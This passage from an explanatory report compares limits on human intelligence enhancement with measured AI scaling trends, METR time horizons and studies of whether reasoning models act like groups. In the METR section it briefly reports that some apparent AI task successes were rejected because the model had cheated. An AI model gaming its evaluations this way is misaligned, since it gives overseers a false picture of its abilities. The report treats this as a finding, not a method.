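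Researchers have bred mice from eggs they made out of stem cells, but by 2025 nobody had done this in people. The projections also assume that genetic effects keep adding up far beyond the range anyone has measured. Each round of selection would use up some of the useful variation, and the scores would become less accurate as generations reshuffled the DNA.

Animal breeding suggests that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. In a comparison by Martin Zuidhof and colleagues, a breed of meat chicken from 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as one from 1957, on the same feed. But rapid growth has given chickens leg and heart problems, and the brain may be easier to damage than to improve.

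### Editing many genes

Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle add useful variants that neither parent has. In January 2025, Peter Visscher and colleagues published a model in *Nature* of what would happen if doctors could safely make many such edits. They estimated that about ten well-chosen edits could greatly reduce the risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's and type 2 diabetes.

Intelligence would be a harder target because no common variant has much effect on it. If each change added 0.2 IQ points, ten changes would add 2 points and a hundred would add 20. In a reply in the same journal, Shai Carmi, Hank Greely and Kevin Mitchell objected that researchers seldom know which variant in a region of DNA causes an effect, that one variant often affects several traits, and that nobody can yet safely make so many changes to an embryo. These objections apply even more strongly to intelligence,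 which depends on thousands of variants.

### What companies sell

Companies have begun selling embryo selection ahead of the evidence for it. In 2021, Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with a polygenic score, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that another American company, Nucleus Genomics, offers predictions of intelligence, height and eye colour. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

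Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports the company's projection of a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the best and the worst, choosing the best would gain about 7 points over an average embryo. This is close to the table's figure for the corrected commercial score, so the projection is possible if the company's score is equally accurate.

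An advertising watchdog found that Nucleus Genomics had overstated how well it could predict IQ and other traits, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus plans to appeal. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called such claims premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

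### Physical limits on neurons

A bigger brain would be harder to wire. If a brain doubled in volume and had twice as many neurons, it would be about 26% wider, so signals between distant regions would have 26% further to travel. Many long nerve fibres carry signals at a speed roughly proportional to their thickness. To avoid delays, each fibre would have to be 26% thicker as well as 26% longer, which would double its volume. With twice as many fibres, the wiring would take up four times as much space in a brain only twice as large. Real brains partly avoid this by connecting mostly nearby neurons, but this divides the brain into more separate regions.

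Smaller neurons would save space, but noise limits how small they can be. A nerve fibre fires when channels in its membrane open, and these sometimes open at random. A single channel opening makes little difference in a thick fibre. In 2005 Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated that in fibres thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre, random openings would set off so many false signals that the fibres would be useless. The thinnest fibres in real brains are about that size.

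The energy limit matters less than it used to. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a person's 86 billion use a little over 500. Doubling that number of neurons would have been a serious burden for our ancestors, but today about two chocolate bars a day would supply the extra energy.

These limits mean that each improvement requires more space, time or energy, but they don't show that present brains are the best possible. As brains evolved, babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal. People today differ a great deal in ability despite having the same kind of neurons, and brain volume has a correlation of only about 0.24 with IQ, so better brains may be possible without an increase in size.

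### Brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and how they affect one another. An emulation of a person might start with exactly that person's knowledge and ability. If it ran a thousand times as fast as the person's brain, it could do 19 years of thinking in a week. Emulation can therefore make a mind faster, but not necessarily better. The emulation's owners could also copy it and have the copies work as a group. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers emulation as a way to increase the supply of trusted human thinking while powerful AI is arriving.

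Scientists trying to emulate brains are still working on very small ones. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists complete wiring maps of two adult fruit flies' brains, each with about 140,000 neurons. No experiment has yet recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Emulation needs such data as well as a wiring map, because the map leaves out how strongly neurons affect each other and how chemicals such as hormones change their behaviour. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but models based on it still reproduce only some of the worm's behaviour.

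Cost is a further obstacle. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure agrees with a 2023 estimate, described in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for checking by hand. Nearly all the money would be spent correcting mistakes in the computer's tracing of neurons, so better AI could make mapping much cheaper. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation will take a few more decades.

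### The existing human range

No method has yet raised a person's abilities beyond the existing human range. The gains from schooling, drugs and choosing among embryos are smaller than the ordinary differences between people, and implants have so far mainly restored lost abilities. A larger gain would be hard to prove because intelligence tests become unreliable far above 145, where too few people score to calibrate them properly. Evidence that someone had exceeded the human range would probably have to come from their achievements, such as solving problems that every other mathematician with the same knowledge had failed to solve.

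Nothing in biology shows that enhancement beyond the present human range is impossible. Nobody carries close to all of the genetic variants associated with higher ability, so repeated embryo selection and large-scale editing could produce people outside that range if the effects keep adding up. A fast brain emulation could exceed what any person can do in a lifetime. Each method depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Even if a clinic could make such an embryo in 2027, nobody could measure the adult's abilities until about 2045.

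## Measurements of single AI systems as compute grows

A larger AI model can be ready for testing within months, unlike an enhanced embryo. Engineers can also let an existing model think for longer and see the same day whether it does better. A system's compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run it. Researchers have measured how more compute affects a single AI system far more thoroughly than anyone has measured enhanced brains.

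### Larger models and more text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. A model as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that loss, a measure of error in predicting text, fell smoothly as they increased the training text, the compute or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Some of these trends held over a range of more than ten-millionfold. Formulas fitted to the trends, called scaling laws, let a laboratory use small, cheap models to forecast how well a large one would predict text.

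Kaplan and colleagues advised laboratories with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher was four times as large but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so it took about the same compute to train. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60%.

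Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula gives how much the loss falls when extra compute is used for a larger model or for more training text.

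| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Predicted loss | Excess over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 times | 1.891 | 0.201 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10 times | 1.859 | 0.169 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 times | 1.814 | 0.124 |

A hundred times as much compute halves the excess loss. The model's uncertainty falls from the equivalent of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens to 6.1, and no model could get below 5.4. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the fit. With their corrected values, the excess in the last row falls by slightly more than half.

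A small fall in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems, one at 90% solves 35%, and one at 99% solves 90%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some reported jumps in ability may come from how tests are scored.

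Scaling laws hold only while there is more text to learn from. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies will run out of high-quality text later this decade, and models can get worse if they learn from text that other models wrote.

### Practice and longer thinking

Starting in 2024, laboratories put much more compute into reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem that a program can check, such as an arithmetic or coding problem, and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages of training have started to use at least as much compute as the initial training to predict text.

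Models trained by reinforcement learning write long chains of thought before answering. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning alone, the model's score on a hard American school mathematics exam rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its chains of thought grew longer during training without any instruction to write more.

Compute that a trained model uses while working on a problem is called test-time compute. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the accuracy of its o1 model rose steadily with the logarithm of test-time compute. Over a limited range, such results fit

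accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

so each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points, b.

This pattern would arise if problems varied widely in how much reasoning they needed. Suppose that 10 problems in a test of 100 need up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, another 10 need between 1,000 and 10,000, and another 10 need between 10,000 and 100,000. Each tenfold increase in reasoning tokens then lets the model solve ten more problems. The line must flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and some problems need knowledge that reasoning can't supply.

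Some test-time compute goes toward pooling many answers from one model, rather than making an individual think for longer. On the same mathematics exam, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI pooled 64 answers per problem by taking the most common one.

Laboratories can also choose between a larger model and a smaller one that uses more compute on each problem. Charlie Snell and colleagues compared the two options in 2024, using the same total compute for each. On problems that the smaller model could already solve some of the time, the extra compute per problem could make it outperform a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better.

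### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest test of how far compute can take a single reasoner, because David Silver and colleagues gave it only the rules, with no human examples to learn from. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but it had started by imitating games between strong human players.

AlphaZero has a single neural network that gives each legal move in a position an initial probability and estimates the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. To search, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimate for every move along the way. It favours moves that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for those that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. In training, it ran 800 of these passes before each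 move, and was more likely to play the moves it had examined most.

The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so AlphaZero can learn from its own games. Training brings the network's first guesses closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to how the games ended. The next search then starts from better guesses.

To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a chess program that was already far stronger than any person. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so the quality of its neural network's evaluations more than made up for examining a thousandth as many positions.

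Search still contributed a great deal, most clearly in AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go. On the Elo scale, a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search, but its network scored only 3,055 when it played its first choice of move. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol scored 3,739, so the network alone would probably have lost to the best human players.

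In 2021 Andy Jones trained similar programs to play Hex, a simpler board game. He found that a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute per move.

Many copies of AlphaZero's network played training games at once, but every copy did the same job. AlphaZero's strength therefore came from practice and thinking time rather than from specialisation among the copies.

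Board games suit AI training better than most fields do. AlphaZero could freely try any move and compute exactly what position would follow. Every game ended with an undisputed result, and its opponent was always about as good as it was. A vaccine developer has no perfect simulator of the human body and can't run 44 million trials in nine hours. Mathematics with a proof checker and code with automatic tests come much closer to these conditions.

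Even in Go, self-play leaves weaknesses that a different kind of opponent can expose. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97% of its games by creating positions in which KataGo failed to respond to a threat to a large ring of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. KataGo had not corrected this weakness over millions of training games because it was playing copies of itself, which had the same weakness.

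### Task lengths

General ability can't be measured by wins, as skill at Go can. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

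The measure suits the study of single reasoners because METR avoids long tasks that people could easily split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. METR usually runs one model with a set of tools, though some of the software it uses, such as Claude Code, can also start helper agents.

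| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About one working week |

The last figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. An earlier 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, had calculated the same rate; before 2024, growth had been about threefold a year. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute, but there was no sign of one by November.

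The trend is more reliable than any single figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval is wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. In the test suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, so the times for the other 26 were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

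A tenfold increase in time horizon also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Most jobs require success more than half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in early 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about an hour and a half at 80%. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate, for example because the model had cheated.

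### Work that is hard to check

METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check, which reinforcement learning also requires. The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

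The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. It puts models and tests on the same scale, so that a model's chance of success depends on how far its ability exceeds the difficulty of the test. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both. Epoch originally set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Newer versions of both have since taken the lead.

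Epoch AI also gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap in data from inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam extrapolated those estimates from Epoch's index, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But METR directly measured an hour and a half on older models, which is six to ten times as long as the companies' figures.

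Differences in context probably explain part of the gap. METR's tasks include all the necessary instructions, so METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer. A task that takes an experienced employee 15 minutes may depend on months of earlier conversations. Some of the tasks at OpenAI and Google may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses.

These measures show how fast single models have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from compute. Newer models are often larger, are better trained and think for longer, and AI now helps to develop them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing part of the research. Even so, METR (2026)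 thought the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Poor returns and falling costs

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the returns to all this compute are very poor. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* collects his eight posts on the subject. The first post is about the scaling laws. In Kaplan and colleagues' results, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

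Ord also objects to charts that show accuracy against the logarithm of test-time compute. Suppose a model scores 40% when it spends $1 on a problem, 50% at $10, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. The chart shows a straight line, which looks like steady progress, but going from 60% to 70% costs a hundred times as much as going from 40% to 50%. A company also pays only once for training that improves every later use of the model, but it pays for longer thinking on each use. Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to this kind of spending.

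Reinforcement learning is inefficient for a different reason. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, but one trained by reinforcement learning may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that this reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. Ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it think three times as long.

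In Ord's model of why agents fail at long tasks, an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks (its 50% horizon) would then succeed on 80% of 3.9-hour tasks. METR's figure for the 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours, so the model is too simple. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

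Finally, Ord argues that the cost of running agents may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks they can do, though he calls the evidence weak and noisy. A commenter in the thread replied that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, in which case customers might keep paying exponentially rising costs. For example, a proof of a famous conjecture is worth far more than routine calculation that takes the same number of hours.

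*Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* replies instead that returns to scale have always been poor, so people should speak of diminishing returns only if models do worse than the known power laws predict. This is a fair point about forecasting, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for the next improvement.

The best answer to Ord is that compute keeps getting cheaper and more effective. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 3 to 6, and companies spend about 2.5 times as much. With the lower figure for algorithms, effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

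At that rate, the hundredfold increase that halves the excess loss in Hoffmann's formula takes two years. But if spending grew 2.5 times a year for ten years, $100 billion would become more than $900 trillion, several times the annual output of the world economy. With a fixed budget, the increase would have to come from better hardware and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that together these cut costs at least fourfold a year. At fourfold, the hundredfold increase would take a little over three years.

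If prices fell fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have recently fallen faster. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has dropped 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of competition between companies.

Ord mostly answers a different question from Genewein and colleagues. Buying a slight improvement in a model is very expensive at any given moment, but the same improvement costs much less a year later. Progress at the frontier therefore depends on continued gains in hardware and algorithms, and could slow sharply if those gains stopped. Ord expects laboratories to divide their money among larger models, reinforcement learning and longer thinking, as each becomes too expensive to expand alone.

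### Human limits that single models exceed

Single models exceed some of the human limits described at the start. Genewein and colleagues write that today's models can take in several books in seconds. At five seconds a book, a model could read the 7,280 books a keen reader might read in a lifetime in about ten hours.

A model's knowledge is also broader than any person's. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about a trillion words, or ten million books of ordinary length. A person would need nearly 1,400 lifetimes to read that much, and many later models have learned from at least ten times as much. People wrote nearly all of this text, and the next section discusses an objection based on that fact.

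Memory is harder to compare. A person can keep about four items in mind, while many models can work with a million tokens at once, roughly seven or eight books. But text in a model's context is more like books open on a desk than items held in mind, and models often overlook or misuse details in very long texts.

People remain far better than models at learning from little experience. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train Chinchilla. Most models also stop changing once training ends, so although they can leave notes for their next session, they don't become more skilled through practice as an employee would. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, better long-term memory and reliable decisions in changing situations among the abilities researchers are still trying to add.

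## Studies of whether one model works like a group

Defenders of the claim about specialisation and coordination can accept that single models have improved enormously and still argue that each model is social on the inside. A model may reason by imitating a discussion, its network may divide the work among specialised parts, and most of its knowledge comes from people's writing.

### Debates within a chain of thought

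Evans and colleagues base their argument that AI reasoning is social on a study two of them co-wrote. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They also gave the problems to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, ordinary models built from the same base models but without the same training in reasoning.

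A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four conversational behaviours in every chain of thought: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciliation of perspectives. The comparison controlled for the problem and the length of the chain. R1's chains were more likely than V3's to contain repeated questions and answers (by 35 percentage points), shifts of perspective (21 points) and reconciliation (19 points). For QwQ the differences were 46, 38 and 34 points, and repeated conflict was also 29 points more likely. These behaviours were more common in R1's chains on harder problems.

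Gemini also judged how many speakers each chain seemed to contain. It counted five in R1's chain for one chemistry problem, including a sceptic who kept rechecking the assumptions. The LessWrong post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from the published charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per chain and ordinary models 1.4.

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning by altering a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into thousands of "features", each of which ideally corresponds to something recognisable. One feature becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened this feature in a small model trained to imitate R1 while the model played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4, one way to make 32 is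 (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

But strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening non-conversational ones, so most of the 28-point gain seems to come from this marker of surprise rather than from conversational features in general.

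In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters to play Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Its output also came to include more self-questioning and self-contradiction, but hardly any more attempts to reconcile its different perspectives.

They also gave copies of the model worked examples before this training. One copy saw dialogues between imaginary characters, and another saw a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps, the first had reached 38% and the second 28%, though the two copies ended up almost equally good. With a different small model, the copy that saw dialogues reached 40% after 150 steps, and the other reached about 18%.

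### Discussion or ordinary checking

Gemini's labels agreed fairly well with those of a human rater and another AI model, so the conversational phrases are really there. It is less clear whether they represent different perspectives. The definition of conflict includes phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right", which people also write when they check their own sums. Kim and colleagues validated the count of speakers on transcripts of debates with two to eight participants, which doesn't test whether Gemini would find several speakers in one person's rough notes.

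The worked examples have a similar problem. In the dialogue that Kim and colleagues print, the characters make a mistake, notice it and recalculate. The matching monologue goes straight to the answer and checks it once. If the other examples are similar, the copy trained on dialogues may have learned faster because it saw mistakes and corrections, whether or not having two characters also helped. A monologue with the same mistakes and corrections would have been a better comparison.

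Strengthening the surprise feature may likewise just make a model check its work more. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a different method to choose features that seemed to represent reasoning. Depending on the model and data, 45–90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. A feature that detects "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, which could change what the model does next even if the feature doesn't represent reasoning or a second point of view.

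A reminder to check can help. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) asked a small model to retry mathematics problems with an instruction to reconsider. Its accuracy rose from 32% to 41%, and it corrected about twice as many wrong answers as it introduced. When models changed their approach without such a reminder, they usually did worse. R1, for example, solved 20% of the problems on which it changed approach and 54% of the others. Models may change approach mainly when they are already stuck, so this doesn't prove that changing approach does harm.

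Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight reasoning models, including the same version of R1, did after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of their further reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. These reflections used 17–48% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The study did not cover any debate before the first answer, which could matter more. Kang and colleagues also found that models learned better from examples with more reflection, mostly because their first answers improved. They suggest that such examples show several routes to a solution, which could also explain why Kim and colleagues' dialogues helped.

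The LessWrong post, which is largely favourable to the study, gives three explanations that fit the evidence. A model may have learned that certain phrases are useful, it may represent several distinct reasoners internally, or it may be combining hypotheses in a way that happens to read like a conversation. Kim and colleagues don't claim to know whether a chain of thought is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They estimate that social behaviour accounts for just over 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy.

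No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiments by early December 2026. R1 and QwQ date from the first half of 2025 and are far behind current models. The study gives good evidence that training for correct answers can produce text that resembles a discussion, and weaker evidence that this resemblance causes the better reasoning.

### What the experts know

The design of some models also suggests a group. In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through all of the network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller networks in a layer, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If x is the token's internal representation, the layer's output is

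y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. If the router chooses two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 70% of the first expert's output plus 30% of the second's. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. According to Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, such models can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters for each token. They can therefore store a great deal without becoming equally expensive to run.

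Dividing the work produces this gain, but the experts are less specialized than a doctor or a lawyer. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues identified the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and they sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning. In the two models they examined, an expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert in a single subject and about 17 for features chosen at random. One possible reason is that unrelated subjects rarely come up in the same text, so a single expert can handle several without confusing them.

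Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Specialization* that the same small "standing committee" of experts did most of the processing in every subject from mathematics to law, while less-used experts handled knowledge of particular subjects. The researchers usually recorded the router's choices only for the last token of each test question. This could exaggerate the overlap, because multiple-choice questions on different subjects may end in much the same way.

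Experts may specialise in something narrower than a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts that do small jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. The more recent *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) attributes part of the overlap between subjects to tokens they share, but finds that experts keep some preference for particular subjects even on those tokens. Some specialisation is necessary, because experts that all received the same inputs would become duplicates and waste their parameters (*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, 2026).

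The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are not the speakers that Gemini identified in chains of thought. QwQ-32B is an ordinary transformer without experts, and its chains of thought still contained plenty of conversation.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that every mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks. A process called Builder has the sole job of switching on other processes, which begin the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. Adding a block requires still more processes to find it, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky called these processes agents, though they are much simpler than the AI agents in this report. If the theory is right, a single child's mind is already a society, so the theory gives no reason to think that a second child would help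 build the tower.

### Other people's work

The argument about where models get their abilities is stronger. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) object to treating large models mainly as intelligent agents. They see the models as a new way for people to use information that others have gathered, and compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. James Evans also co-wrote this article.

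Shalizi (2025), another of the authors, explains in a blog post that culture always passes from one mind to another through something external, such as speech or a diagram. A cultural technology changes how this happens, as printing did, and Shalizi considers language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) compare them with libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. The comparison with markets recalls Hayek's example of tin, in which one price summarises what thousands of people know.

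A model summarises much more than a price does. Chinchilla's training text would take up about six terabytes, while its 70 billion parameters fit into about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model is about a fortieth of the size of the text, so it can't store all the text word for word and has to keep patterns that many writers share. Those writers included specialists in every field, so the model benefits from a division of labour that took place before its training.

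This supports the historical reading of the claim, since today's language models would have very little knowledge without human culture. However, this report classes learning from human culture as accumulation, and a model that has learned from many people is still one reasoner when it solves a problem. AlphaZero learned without human games, so not every capable system needs knowledge accumulated by people.

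Describing models as information retrieval has also become less convincing since 2025. OpenAI's agents could not have looked up their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, because nobody had written it. They may well have combined known methods, but human mathematicians do that too, and people don't usually call it retrieval.

### When everything counts as a group

If interacting parts are enough for coordination, the claim is true by definition, as it is when a brain counts as a collective of neurons. Even the workings of a pocket calculator would count as coordination, because the circuit that adds one column of digits passes a carry to the next. So would those of AIXI, which combines the predictions of many possible programs. The claim also wouldn't help a laboratory choose between one larger model and many cooperating copies, because both have more interacting parts.

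Defenders of the claim that one model works like a group need a definition of a group that some intelligent systems don't meet. A practical test is whether a part of the system could attempt the task alone and can hold information that the other parts lack until it communicates with them. If so, it makes sense to call the parts members of a group.

| System and parts | Could a part attempt the task alone? | Can parts hold different information? | Group? |
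|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer and a writer making a product | Yes, but badly | Yes | Yes |
| Ants choosing a nest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons in a brain | No | Yes | No |
| Experts in a mixture-of-experts model | No | Yes | No |
| Voices in one chain of thought | Yes | No, since all of them can draw on the whole chain | No |
| Separate attempts by one model, pooled by a vote | Yes | Only their own reasoning | Yes, but without specialisation |
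| AI agents with separate notes and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An expert in a mixture-of-experts model fails the first question because it only turns one list of numbers into another and can't produce an answer without the rest of the network. The voices in a chain of thought fail the second because they can't reproduce the hidden-profile experiments, in which each person knew facts that the others didn't, or benefit from having observers in different places.

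Whether something works like a group can be a matter of degree. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain. In experiments, each half could then respond to things shown only to it. In this respect, such a brain is more like a group than an ordinary brain is, because the halves of an ordinary brain constantly exchange information.

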